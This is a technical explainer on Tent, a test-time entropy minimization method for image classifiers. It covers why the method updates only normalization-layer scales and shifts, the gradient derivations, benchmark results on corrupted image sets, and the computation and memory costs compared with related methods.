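# Why test-time entropy minimization updates only the scale and shift parameters of normalization layers

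## Entropy minimization at test time and the parameters it updates

Test-time entropy minimization adapts a trained classifier to new conditions while the classifier is in use. For each incoming batch of data, it measures how uncertain the classifier's predictions are, then adjusts some of the classifier's parameters to make them more certain, without using labels. Tent (short for "test entropy"), which established the technique in 2020, updates only a small part of the network, one scale and one shift per channel in the normalization layers, and leaves all other weights unchanged.

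Such methods are needed because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by what changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a driving system trained in clear weather is used in fog or snow. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. The methods in the survey deal almost entirely with covariate shift, as does most of the evidence on Tent.

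*Fully Test-time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Tent, considers a strict version of the problem in which the user has only a trained model (the source model) and unlabelled test data. The source data may be private, too large to process on a phone or a robot, or no longer available. This rules out older forms of domain adaptation, which train on source and target data together. The user also can't rely on test-time training, which adapts the model on an auxiliary task, such as predicting an image's rotation, that must be part of the original training. Wang and colleagues named their setting fully test-time adaptation. It requires only that the model has learned its task from labels, outputs probabilities and allows gradients to pass through it, as ordinary image classifiers do.

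### Prediction entropy and its gradient

A classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit zₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the Shannon entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. Computing H doesn't require the true label, so it can serve as a loss at test time. Researchers had long added entropy terms to other losses in semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation, but Tent uses the average entropy of the batch as its only loss.

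The gradient at the logits shows what a step on this loss does. The softmax has the derivative ∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pⱼ(1[j = k] − pₖ), where the bracket equals 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Substituting it into the derivative of H gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, the two terms in pₖ alone cancel, and what remains is

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

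*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for image classification, and *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026) gives it for a navigation agent.

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a class's logit rises if its probability exceeds exp(−H), where H is the entropy, and falls if its probability is lower. For three classes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90 and the threshold about 0.41. The gradients are about −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14, so the step raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If the second class is correct, this makes the prediction worse. The gradient vanishes for both uniform and certain predictions, so predictions of intermediate confidence contribute most of the update. Huang and colleagues stress that entropy minimization acts on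 every class at once, and so pushes down close runners-up that may well include the true class.

Tent can change a model's predictions, although on this account entropy minimization should only make the model more confident in them. This is possible because Tent updates parameters shared by all inputs instead of adjusting the logits directly, so evidence from many images can switch the predicted class of one. Wang and colleagues show corrupted images for which this happened, and note that optimizing each image independently would only increase confidence, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

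A model's entropy is a fair indicator of how much a shift in the data hurts it, but a much weaker indicator of whether a particular update will help. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021), in *tent*, the conference slides on the method, compared the source model's entropy with its loss on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-100 image set and found a rank correlation of 0.61. The changes in entropy and loss caused by adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22, and in some cases entropy fell while the loss rose.

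### Normalization layers: statistics, scales and shifts

A normalization layer works in two stages. It standardizes each feature x with a mean μ and a variance σ², and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Each channel has its own γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A channel is one feature map in a convolutional network and one coordinate of the vector that represents a token in a transformer. *Ramen* (2026) points out that the second stage has much the same form in all the common normalization layers. The layers differ in where μ and σ² come from.

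Batch normalization computes the mean and variance of each channel over all the images in a batch and all positions within them. During training, it also keeps running averages of these values. It normally uses these averages at inference, so a prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch. Layer normalization standardizes across the features of a single example or token. Group normalization divides the channels of a single example into groups and standardizes each group separately. Neither layer nor group normalization stores statistics from training.

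"Updating the normalization layers" can therefore mean re-estimating the statistics μ and σ² or changing the affine parameters γ and β. The layer estimates the statistics by averaging features, and no gradient updates them. The affine parameters are learned weights, which training sets by gradient descent on labelled examples and Tent then updates by gradient descent on entropy.

Changing only the normalization statistics is itself an adaptation method. *norm.py*, part of the code that accompanies Tent, switches batch normalization to the statistics of the test data and leaves γ and β unchanged. It is the natural baseline for Tent because the difference between their results shows the effect of learning new scales and shifts. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) makes the same distinction in its CIFAR-10-C experiments, between a statistics-only method and Tent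 with one gradient update per batch. A transformer with layer normalization has no equivalent baseline because it stores no source statistics to replace, and Tent can change only γ and β.

### The Tent loop, step by step

*tent.py*, a 125-line program that adapts the original code to group and layer normalization as well, contains the whole method. Some of the work happens once, before any test data arrive:

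1. Collect γ and β from every normalization layer and give these, and only these, to the optimizer.
2. Freeze all the other parameters.
3. In batch-normalization layers, discard the stored source mean and variance. From then on the layer has to compute both from each test batch.

The rest repeats for every batch:

4. Run the batch through the network and keep the predictions.
5. Average the entropy of those predictions and backpropagate it to γ and β.
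6. Take one optimizer step, clear the gradients and return the predictions from step 4.

In step 5, the gradient still passes through the frozen layers, but they do not change. For each channel, the gradient for β is the sum of the incoming gradient over all examples and positions. The gradient for γ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the standardized feature. The optimizer then moves both parameters in the direction that lowers entropy. Maharana and colleagues write this update with a plus sign, which would raise entropy if taken literally.

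Step 6 returns predictions computed before the update, so the new γ and β first take effect on the next batch. The current batch benefits from earlier updates and, with batch normalization, from its own statistics. Updates accumulate by default, but an "episodic" option restores a saved copy of the source model before each batch. With a single step per batch, the gradient update would then have no effect on predictions, because the program would undo it before using it.

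The first version of the paper described the scale and shift as parameters added to the network and initialized to one and zero, so that the model began unchanged, whereas *tent.py* starts from the γ and β learned in training. The file's compatibility check still rejects any network without batch normalization, even though the rest of the code would adapt such a network.

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues set the batch size to 64 and the learning rate to 0.00025. Huang and colleagues still used that learning rate to run Tent on ImageNet-C in 2026. Tent also has an offline form, which adapts over the whole test set before making its predictions in a final pass, so its error rates are not directly comparable with online ones.

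### Benchmarks and headline results

The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Each applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five severities, to the test images of the original dataset. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. In the Tent experiments, the corruptions appeared only at test time.

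On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, the unadapted model of Wang and colleagues misclassified 67.2% of images, compared with 21.0% of clean ones. Updating only the normalization statistics reduced the error to 42.6%, and Tent, in its offline form, reduced it to 37.3%. The statistics update accounted for 24.6 of the 29.9 points Tent recovered and required no gradient step, while the learned scales (γ) and shifts (β) added the other 5.3. The two contributions are hard to separate completely, because Tent did worse when it changed γ and β but kept the old statistics.

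Results on ImageNet-C are similar. Averaged over all five severities, the error was 49.9% with new statistics, 44.0% with online Tent and 42.3% with offline Tent. For comparison, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2021) measured an accuracy of 39.2% (an error of 60.8%) for an unadapted ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. New statistics reduced that error to 51.3%, close to the 49.9% in the Tent paper.

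The averages hide a wide spread. The first version of the paper listed ImageNet-C errors by corruption at the highest severity, after offline adaptation, and a few of them show the range:

| Corruption | Unadapted | New statistics alone | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.2% | 88.1% | 74.3% |
| Defocus blur | 84.2% | 87.0% | 74.2% |
| Fog | 79.6% | 52.7% | 40.6% |
| Contrast | 95.4% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
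| JPEG compression | 61.3% | 66.4% | 47.4% |

For defocus blur and JPEG compression, the new statistics alone reduced accuracy, but adding the learned scales and shifts raised it above its original level. Under the contrast corruption, even the adapted model misclassified four in five images.

The adjustment that Tent learns carries over to images it did not adapt on. When Wang and colleagues adapted on corrupted copies of the CIFAR-100 training images and then measured error on the test images, the error fell further, to 34.2%. This gain came from the larger number of images, since the difference was below 0.1 points when the sets were the same size. Tent also helped in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. A network trained on street scenes from a video game scored 28.8% (by overlap with the correct regions) on real streets, 31.4% with new statistics and 35.8% with Tent.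 But Tent brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, test sets that repeat the original data collection and so contain natural shifts of an unknown kind.

### Why Wang and colleagues restricted the update

Earlier work on entropy minimization in semi-supervised and few-shot learning updated all the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues considered this the natural choice but rejected it for their setting, where the source data is unavailable. The weights are then the only remaining record of that data, and changing them could make the model drift away from its training data and the task it had learned. They also thought full optimization would be too sensitive and too slow during testing, because a deep network is a complicated function of very many parameters.

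From this they concluded that the adjustable part should have fewer parameters than the model and be less non-linear, since it only corrects the model, which does the task. Scales and shifts meet both conditions. They make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the output of each normalization layer is linear in them, though the final prediction is not, because non-linear layers follow. Wang and colleagues called this linear, low-dimensional form modulation and expected it to make optimization stable and efficient. Scales and shifts had also already worked well with normalization, and other researchers had used them to switch a single network between tasks.

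*MixTTA* (2026) states the rationale more bluntly: Tent freezes the other weights to avoid overfitting and catastrophic collapse, in which the adapted model assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes. The original Tent paper was more tentative. It compared its choice with updating the last layer and with updating all the weights, but its closing discussion treats the best set of parameters as an open question whose answer may depend on the loss.

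### The convention in 2026

Most test-time adaptation methods update γ and β, according to *Ramen*. *AcTTA* (2026) also calls this common practice, but argues for departing from it. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which can occasionally request a label, updates only normalization parameters on unlabelled batches and updates the classifier head only when a label arrives.

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort methods by what they change: the input, a small part of the existing parameters, newly added modules, most or all of the network, or an external memory. Normalization updates are one branch of the second group. They recommend the smallest scope that captures the expected shift, which is close to the original argument for Tent but does not single out γ and β.

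Tent can be used on vision transformers, which have layer normalization instead of batch normalization, by updating the scales and shifts of those layers. Huang and colleagues adapt CLIP, a transformer-based model that matches images with text, by changing only the γ and β of the layer normalization in its image encoder. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the larger of their two models, Tent raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 42.8%. Their own method, which trains the same kind of parameters with a different loss and also corrects the outputs for bias towards particular classes, reached 50.4%. Maharana and colleagues are therefore too strict when they list Tent among the methods that require batch normalization. They are right, however, that adjusting batch-normalization statistics, which they describe as the cornerstone of efficient test-time adaptation, does not carry over to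 vision transformers.

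## Counting the parameters and the cost of updating them

Updating only the scales and shifts, γ and β, saves roughly a third of the computation needed to update every weight and, in a convolutional network, about half of the memory for intermediate results. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (2022), like Wang and colleagues, calls the approach efficient because γ and β make up so little of the network, but the parameter count is a poor guide to the computation and memory a gradient step needs. Those depend mainly on how far back through the network the gradient must be computed and how many intermediate results the device has to keep for it.

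### The count for two common networks

ResNet-50 has 53 batch-normalization layers, one after each convolution. Each block contains three convolutions, and the first block of every stage has a fourth on its shortcut connection.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Blocks | Normalized channels per block | Extra channels on the shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | – | – | – | 64 |
| Stage 1 | 3 | 64 + 64 + 256 | 256 | 1,408 |
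| Stage 2 | 4 | 128 + 128 + 512 | 512 | 3,584 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 256 + 256 + 1,024 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Stage 4 | 3 | 512 + 512 + 2,048 | 2,048 | 11,264 |
| All | 16 | | | 26,560 |

One γ and one β per channel add up to 53,120 affine parameters out of about 25.6 million, or 0.2%. The classifier head has 2,049,000 parameters, almost 39 times as many, because it turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores and adds a bias to each.

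ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that represents each 16-by-16-pixel patch of an image as a vector of 768 numbers. It has 25 normalization layers, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. Each layer has a scale and a shift for each of the 768 numbers, so the model has 25 × 768 × 2 = 38,400 affine parameters, or 0.04% of its total of about 86 million. The classification head has 769,000 parameters.

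Experiments on transformers often update fewer parameters than that. The two baseline methods that *MixTTA* timed change 27,648 parameters, which belong to 18 of the 25 normalization layers. Extending them to all 12 blocks raises the count to 36,864, which still excludes the final normalization layer.

### Computation: two passes' worth of work instead of three

Take a linear layer with input a, weights W and output aW, and let g be the gradient of the loss at its output. A full training step performs three matrix products of the same size in this layer:

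- aW, the forward pass
- gWᵀ, which carries the gradient back to the layer before
- aᵀg, which is the gradient for the weights

Convolutions follow the same pattern, and normalization layers add little arithmetic by comparison. If a forward pass takes F operations, updating all the weights takes about 3F in total. Tent skips aᵀg because W does not change, but it still has to compute gWᵀ in every layer between the loss and the earliest normalization layer. That layer comes right after the first convolution in ResNet-50 and at the start of the first block in ViT-B/16, so the gradient has to pass through nearly the whole network. Tent therefore takes about 2F. Updating only the head takes little more than F, since the gradient stops there.

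Published operation counts agree with this estimate. *SURGEON* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.1 billion operations per image for ResNet-50 when the network only re-estimates its normalization statistics, and 8.2 billion with Tent. The paper also tests two versions of its own method, one that updates every layer and one that updates only normalization layers, and comparing them provides a check on the third F. On ResNeXt-29, a smaller convolutional network, a forward pass for a batch of eight images took 8.4 billion operations. Both versions run an extra forward and backward pass on one of the eight images, so they should take an eighth more than 3F and 2F, or 28.4 and 18.9 billion operations. The reported figures are 28.3 and 18.5 billion.

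Running time follows the operation counts less closely. On a Jetson Xavier NX, a small Nvidia board for embedded systems, Ma and colleagues measured 25.4 milliseconds per batch for the statistics-only update and 65.6 for Tent. Tent therefore took 2.6 times as long, rather than the 2 times expected from the operation counts, but it lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C from 44.0% to 41.9%. The two versions of SURGEON took 117.4 and 78.8 milliseconds, very close to the expected 3:2 ratio.

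Updating only the scale and shift parameters saved less time on a workstation GPU. In *Supplementary for Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Lee, Das and colleagues timed a segmentation network at 529 milliseconds with Tent and 625 with SWR, a method that updates all the weights. SWR took 18% longer, not 50%, even though it also computes a regularization term.

The number of affine parameters has almost no effect on speed. When *MixTTA* extended one of its baselines from 27,648 parameters to 36,864, the time for 50,000 images rose from 477 to 481 seconds. The smaller set leaves out the last three blocks, but the gradient still has to pass through them to reach the earlier ones.

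Skipping images is another way to save computation, but it runs into a similar obstacle. EATA, a successor to Tent, ignores images whose predictions have high entropy. *MECTA* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports that EATA used only 56% of the images for its updates on ImageNet-C, yet lists the same number of operations per image for EATA as for Tent. With batch statistics, the gradient from a retained image also reaches the discarded ones through the mean and variance they share, so a program cannot simply drop the discarded images from the backward pass.

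Wang and colleagues also report that Tent needed about 80 times less computation than two domain-adaptation methods on a digit-recognition task. The difference comes from processing fewer images, not from updating only γ and β. Tent made one pass over the target data, while the other methods trained for ten epochs on the target data and a source set about seven times as large, so they processed about 80 times as many images. To reduce computation further, Wang and colleagues suggest a loss defined on intermediate features, since any loss on the predictions requires running the whole network.

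### Memory: what a gradient step has to keep

During ordinary inference, a device can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it, so peak memory use depends on the largest layer. For a gradient step, the device has to keep some of these outputs until the backward pass needs them. In a normalization layer, the gradient for β uses only the incoming gradient g, which the backward pass produces anyway. The gradient for γ also uses the standardized features x̂, so the device has to store all of them from the forward pass.

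For ResNet-50, this comes to about 11.1 million values per image of 224 by 224 pixels. At four bytes each, they take up 44.5 MB, so a batch of 64 images needs 2,845 MB, which matches the figure Hong and colleagues give for Tent. For the statistics-only update they give 206 MB, the size of the largest single layer. Ma and colleagues list 2,714 and 196 MB for the same quantities because they count a megabyte as 2²⁰ bytes. The 53,120 parameters themselves occupy 0.2 MB.

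Updating only the normalization parameters does save some memory, because a frozen convolution needs only its weights to pass the gradient back, whereas a convolution that is being trained must also store its input. Ma and colleagues report 5,317 MB for CoTTA, a method that updates every weight, so Tent needs about half as much. The ratio is similar for their two CIFAR networks. *TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) had already found a similar saving in supervised training. Fine-tuning a mobile network in batches of eight took 391 MB when all weights were updated and 192 MB when only the normalization layers and the head were. The review *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) also concludes that memory use does not fall in proportion to the number of trainable parameters.

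Nearly all these figures are calculated from what a program must store rather than measured on a device. Real programs also hold weights and temporary buffers, which narrow the relative gap between adaptation and inference. When Hong and colleagues profiled Tent on ResNet-50, the backward pass raised memory use to more than five times that of inference, less than the factor of 14 between their calculated figures.

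### When shifts alone need the same storage

The gradient for β does not involve x̂, so updating only shifts and other biases should remove most of the storage. Cai and colleagues proposed this and calculated 32 MB for the biases and the head together, compared with 31 MB for the head alone. Their calculation treats a normalization layer as a linear layer, which is correct if μ and σ are fixed, as when they are the stored source statistics. The gradient at the layer's input is then γg/σ, which contains no stored features.

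If the layer computes μ and σ from the current data, every input also affects the output through them, and the gradient of the loss L becomes

∂L/∂x = (γ/σ) · (g − mean(g) − x̂ · mean(g · x̂))

The last term contains x̂, so the device has to store or recompute the standardized features even if γ and β are both frozen, as long as some earlier layer still needs a gradient. Tent uses batch statistics, so dropping γ from its update would save almost no memory. Layer and group normalization always compute their statistics from the current example, so they always have this requirement. The networks in the TinyTL experiments used group normalization, so the calculated 32 MB is too low for exact backpropagation. A program could reach 32 MB by treating the statistics as constants in the backward pass, but it would compute a different gradient.

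The activation function also affects how much must be stored. Cai and colleagues note that ReLU needs only one stored bit per value, to record whether the input was negative, while smooth functions such as the sigmoid need the full 32-bit input. Vision transformers use a smooth function, GELU, and their attention layers multiply activations together, which also requires storing them.

*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) reports that Tent on ViT-B/16 uses a peak of 6.36 GB of GPU memory with 64 images at a time and 0.44 GB with one. Each additional image therefore takes about 94 MB, of which the 25 normalization layers account for only 15 MB. Adding the GELU inputs, the attention weights, and the queries, keys and values brings the total to roughly 88 MB. Backpropagation needs all of these to carry the gradient through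 the frozen blocks. Updating every weight would also require storing the inputs of the linear layers, about 51 MB by the same count, so updating only the normalization parameters saves a little over a third of the activation memory on this transformer.

### Adapting with less memory

The simplest remedy is to process fewer images at once. In a network with layer or group normalization, the prediction for one image does not depend on the others, so a program can run 64 images one by one, add up their gradients and take a single step. The 0.44 GB figure comes from this method. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the error was 53.3% whether the images were processed one by one or together.

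Batch normalization does not allow this, because a small batch gives poor estimates of the mean and variance. Hong and colleagues gave every method roughly the activation memory that a statistics-only update needs for 128 images, which is 411 MB for ResNet-50. Within that limit, Tent could fit only eight images per batch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged 3.5%, compared with 48.5% for the statistics-only update. The model went through all the corruptions in sequence without a reset, so accumulated damage from earlier updates is part of this failure. But EATA, which is more stable, reached only 41.4%. When memory is limited, using it for a larger batch can improve a batch-normalized model's accuracy more than using it for gradient updates.

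The paper's method, MECTA, replaces the batch-normalization layer and reduces storage in three ways. It averages statistics over successive batches, and discounts old ones faster when the data change, which makes small batches usable. It stores only a random selection of channels at each step, so the other channels are not updated. It also stops storing features in layers whose statistics have settled. Under the same budget, EATA with MECTA could use 30 images per batch and reached 56.7%. With 64 images per batch, MECTA cut EATA's storage from 2,845 to 847 MB and lowered its accuracy by about two points. Gradient checkpointing, a general technique that discards activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, needed at least 1,618 MB and about a quarter more operations than Tent alone.

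SURGEON discards individual stored activations. For each batch, it estimates which layers have large gradients and which use the most memory, then prunes more heavily in layers with small gradients or high memory use. The forward pass still uses the complete activations, so pruning affects only the weight gradients.

*EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) freezes the original network and attaches four or five small trainable networks to it, each with one normalization layer and one convolution block. These additions must first be trained for a few epochs on source data, so the method is not fully test-time adaptation. For ResNet-50 with batches of 32 images, Song and colleagues calculated total memory use of 438 or 747 MB, depending on the number of additions, compared with 1,486 MB for Tent. They also ran TinyTL with an entropy loss on the CIFAR datasets. It used 379 MB, compared with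 925 MB for Tent, but its error was slightly higher, even when the model was reset for each corruption.

Ma and colleagues compared most of these methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a ResNet-50 and 64 images per batch:

| Method | What it updates by gradient | Stored activations | Operations per image | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | nothing | 196 MB | 4.1 billion | 60.5% |
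| Tent | γ and β | 2,714 MB | 8.2 billion | 55.2% |
| MECTA with Tent | γ and β, in selected layers and channels | 651 MB | 8.2 billion | 70.1% |
| SURGEON, normalization layers | γ and β | 912 MB | 9.7 billion | 55.2% |
| SURGEON, all layers | all weights | 1,125 MB | 13.4 billion | 55.5% |
| EcoTTA | added networks | 1,503 MB | 10.1 billion | 54.2% |
| CoTTA | all weights | 5,317 MB | 103.7 billion | 54.4% |

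The all-layer version of SURGEON updates about 480 times as many parameters as Tent but needs less than half the memory, with nearly the same error. Memory alone is therefore a weak reason for choosing γ and β. MECTA had a higher error here than the statistics-only update. Hong and colleagues had a similar result when they combined MECTA with Tent on an ordinary ResNet-50, and their good results came from combining it with EATA. CoTTA uses most of its 103.7 billion operations to make predictions on many altered copies of each image, so that total doesn't show how much computation is needed to update all the weights.

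Some methods, such as *LeanTTA* (2025), adapt with forward passes alone, mostly by correcting normalization statistics. They don't need to store activations for a gradient, but they also don't learn γ and β from the entropy of the predictions.

### Where the small count does save memory

Some of the memory used in a gradient step grows with the number of trainable parameters. The program stores one gradient value for each parameter. Gradient descent with momentum, which Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet, adds one more value per parameter, and Adam, which they used on the other datasets, adds two. Resetting the model also requires a backup of the original values of whatever has changed.

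One copy of ResNet-50's weights takes 102 MB, so updating all of them adds 307 MB for gradients, momentum and a backup. For ViT-B/16, updating all the weights adds about 1 GB, or 1.4 GB with Adam. Updating only γ and β adds less than 1 MB in every case.

Whether the low parameter count matters depends on the batch size. Hong and colleagues call the memory for parameters and gradients small compared with the stored activations, which is true with 64 images. On ResNet-50, restricting the update at that batch size saves about 2.7 GB of activations and 0.3 GB of everything else. With one image at a time on ViT-B/16, it saves about 51 MB of activations and 1 GB of gradients, momentum and backup, while Tent itself needs only 0.44 GB. The low parameter count is therefore an advantage for a transformer on a small device.

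The same saving applies to methods that compare the adapted model with the source model to limit how far it moves. According to Lee and colleagues, SWR needs a second copy of the entire network, while EATA needs a second copy of only the affine parameters. *tent.py* does not take advantage of this saving, because it saves the complete model for its resets even though γ and β are the only learned weights that change. If it saved only those, about 480 sets of them, each adapting ResNet-50 to a different camera or weather condition, would fit in the space of one full copy.

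## What a scale and a shift per channel can correct

A scale γ and a shift β can amplify a channel, weaken it, switch it off or reverse its sign, and they can change how easily it activates the next layer. They cannot mix channels, but the frozen layers that follow still do, and training γ and β on labels can greatly change what a network does. In experiments so far, the entropy loss has limited Tent at least as much as the small number of parameters has.

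### The gradients of γ and β

In the layer's output y = γx̂ + β, where x̂ is again the standardized feature, the same γ and β apply to all N values of a channel in a batch, one for every image and position. Let gᵢ = ∂H/∂yᵢ be the gradient of the average entropy H at the i-th of these outputs. Since ∂yᵢ/∂β = 1 and ∂yᵢ/∂γ = x̂ᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂H/∂β = Σᵢ gᵢ

∂H/∂γ = Σᵢ gᵢ x̂ᵢ

With batch statistics, the values x̂ᵢ average to zero, so the second sum is N times the covariance between the gradient and the feature. The shift's update depends on the average gradient, while the scale's update depends on how the gradient rises or falls with the feature. If raising a channel's high values and lowering its low values by the same amount would reduce entropy, γ would grow and β would not change.

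Earlier layers cannot make these two changes, because standardization would cancel any shift or rescaling of a whole channel. Batch normalization therefore removes two parts of the gradient before passing it back to its input, the part that all the channel's values share and the part that rises or falls in proportion to the feature. Only β and γ can set the mean and spread of the channel that the next layer receives.

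### A scale is a diagonal matrix

For all the channels together, the layer computes y = Γx̂ + β, where Γ is a matrix with the scales on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the next layer is linear, with weights W and bias b, its output is

W(Γx̂ + β) + b = (WΓ)x̂ + (Wβ + b)

Raising one scale by 10% therefore has the same effect as a 10% increase in every weight that the next layer applies to that channel. In ViT-B/16, the second normalization layer of each block feeds a linear layer with 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million. Tent can use γ only to rescale each of that matrix's 768 columns independently, and β only to change the layer's bias.

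Most convolutional networks have a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between the normalization layer and the next convolution. For a positive scale,

ReLU(γx̂ + β) = γ · ReLU(x̂ + β/γ)

so the scale still carries through to the next layer's weights, while the ratio of β to γ sets the threshold above which the channel is active. A channel with γ = 1 and β = −0.5 is active where x̂ exceeds 0.5. If γ doubles, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the channel responds to more of the image.

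### What new statistics have already corrected

Suppose a corruption multiplies every value of a channel by a positive number a and adds b. The batch mean changes from μ to aμ + b and the standard deviation from σ to aσ, so the standardized feature becomes

(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ = x̂

This is the same value as before the corruption, if we ignore the small constant ε. New batch statistics exactly undo a gain or an offset in a single channel without any gradient step, and the trained γ and β still suit the result. Any improvement Tent makes over the statistics-only baseline must therefore come from something other than undoing such a gain or offset.

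The argument does not apply to transformers, because layer normalization standardizes each token across its channels. This removes a gain or offset common to all the channels but not one that affects a single channel. In a transformer, γ and β may therefore also have to make some of the corrections that new statistics make in a convolutional network.

To find out what the learned scales and shifts contribute, Wang and colleagues compared the features of four networks on CIFAR-100-C images with Gaussian noise: the source model, the model with new normalization statistics, Tent, and an oracle optimized on the correct test labels. The noise moved the source model's features away from those of the same images without noise, and new statistics brought them back towards the clean features. Tent's features were less like the clean ones than those of the model with new statistics, and more like the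 oracle's. The feature means showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues concluded that the learned scales and shifts have a task-specific effect, distinct from normalization.

The comparison covers only one type of corruption and consists mostly of plots, but the result is plausible. For example, a channel that detects fine texture may help classify clean images but carry mostly noise in noisy ones. Lowering its scale would improve the predictions, even though it would make the features less like those of clean images.

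### Which channels entropy minimization amplifies

*Ramen* analyses this reweighting for CLIP, which scores each class by the dot product of an image vector and a text vector that describes the class. The analysis assumes two classes, one normalization layer directly before the scores, and one gradient step from γ = 1 and β = 0. Let δ be the difference between the two text vectors in a given channel. The difference between the logits, z₁ − z₀, is then the sum of δx̂ over all channels.

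With two classes, the entropy gradient simplifies to ∂H/∂z₁ = −p₀p₁(z₁ − z₀). Inserting this into the gradient for γ gives the scale after one step with learning rate η:

γ = 1 + η · mean[p₀p₁ (z₁ − z₀) δx̂]

where the mean is over the images. A scale grows if the channel's contribution usually has the same sign as the total, and shrinks if it usually has the opposite sign. Entropy minimization thus strengthens the channels that agree with the model's current predictions. This helps if most of those predictions are right.

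The theorem in *Ramen* describes each channel's share of the total scale, since multiplying every scale by the same number does not change the direction of the image vector. If the d channels are uncorrelated, the share of channel h after the step is

r_h = (1 + η δ_h² M_h) / (d + η Σⱼ δⱼ² Mⱼ)

where M_h is the mean of p₀p₁x̂_h² over the images. All the scales grow in this case, but a channel gains share only if its δ²M is above average. That requires the two class descriptions to differ in this channel and the feature to take large values, positive or negative, on images the model is unsure about. Take two channels with δ = 1, M₁ = 0.20 and M₂ = 0.05, and a learning rate of 1. Their shares move from 50% each to 53.3% and 46.7%.

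The gradient for the shift β is −mean[p₀p₁(z₁ − z₀)]δ. It is close to zero when the images are balanced between the classes, so nearly all of the correction comes from the scales. If one class dominates, the step moves β towards that class in every channel.

These formulas do not distinguish a feature that varies with the object from one that varies with the weather. In a stream that mixes foggy, noisy and blurred images, a channel that encodes the corruption can vary as much as one that encodes the class, and the update may amplify the corruption channel. *Ramen* therefore gives each test image its own update. It stores the gradients of earlier images. For each test image, it retrieves the gradients of similar images, in equal numbers from each predicted class, updates the model with them, makes a prediction and then resets the model. On CIFAR-100-C with all 15 corruptions mixed, 40.9% of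 the retrieved images had the same corruption as the test image, compared with 6.7% for a random choice.

In that test, accuracy was 37.1% without adaptation, 41.2% with Tent and 46.1% with the new method. Both methods update only normalization parameters, so the difference of almost five points comes from which images supply the gradient and how each method uses it. The experiments support the theorem only indirectly, because they measure accuracy rather than the channel shares. A real network also has many normalization layers, and adapting it takes many steps.

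### From FiLM to Tent

Researchers were using scales and shifts to steer networks years before Tent. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) used them to answer questions about images. The method, feature-wise linear modulation, scales and shifts each feature map by amounts that depend on another input. A second network processes the question and outputs a scale γ and a shift β for each feature map of the image network, so the image network can process the same image differently for different questions. FiLM halved the best previous error on CLEVR, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning about a scene.

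*Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) traces the technique back to image stylization and explains that it is appealing because two numbers per feature map are enough to amplify, weaken, remove or negate the whole map. In FiLM, supervised training determines how the second network computes those numbers. Tent has no second network and uses no labels, so it optimizes the numbers directly on the test data.

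The first version of the Tent paper, with its inserted scales and shifts, was closer to FiLM. If a new pair γ′ and β′ comes directly after a normalization layer, the two pairs merge into one:

γ′(γx̂ + β) + β′ = (γ′γ)x̂ + (γ′β + β′)

Inserting a new scale γ′ and shift β′ after the trained ones adds no expressive power, but it changes how the parameters learn. Because γ′ multiplies the trained scale γ, a channel whose γ is close to zero keeps a scale close to zero. Tent can increase the scale of such a channel if it updates γ itself. Inserted parameters, however, do not require a normalization layer.

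### How much scales and shifts can express

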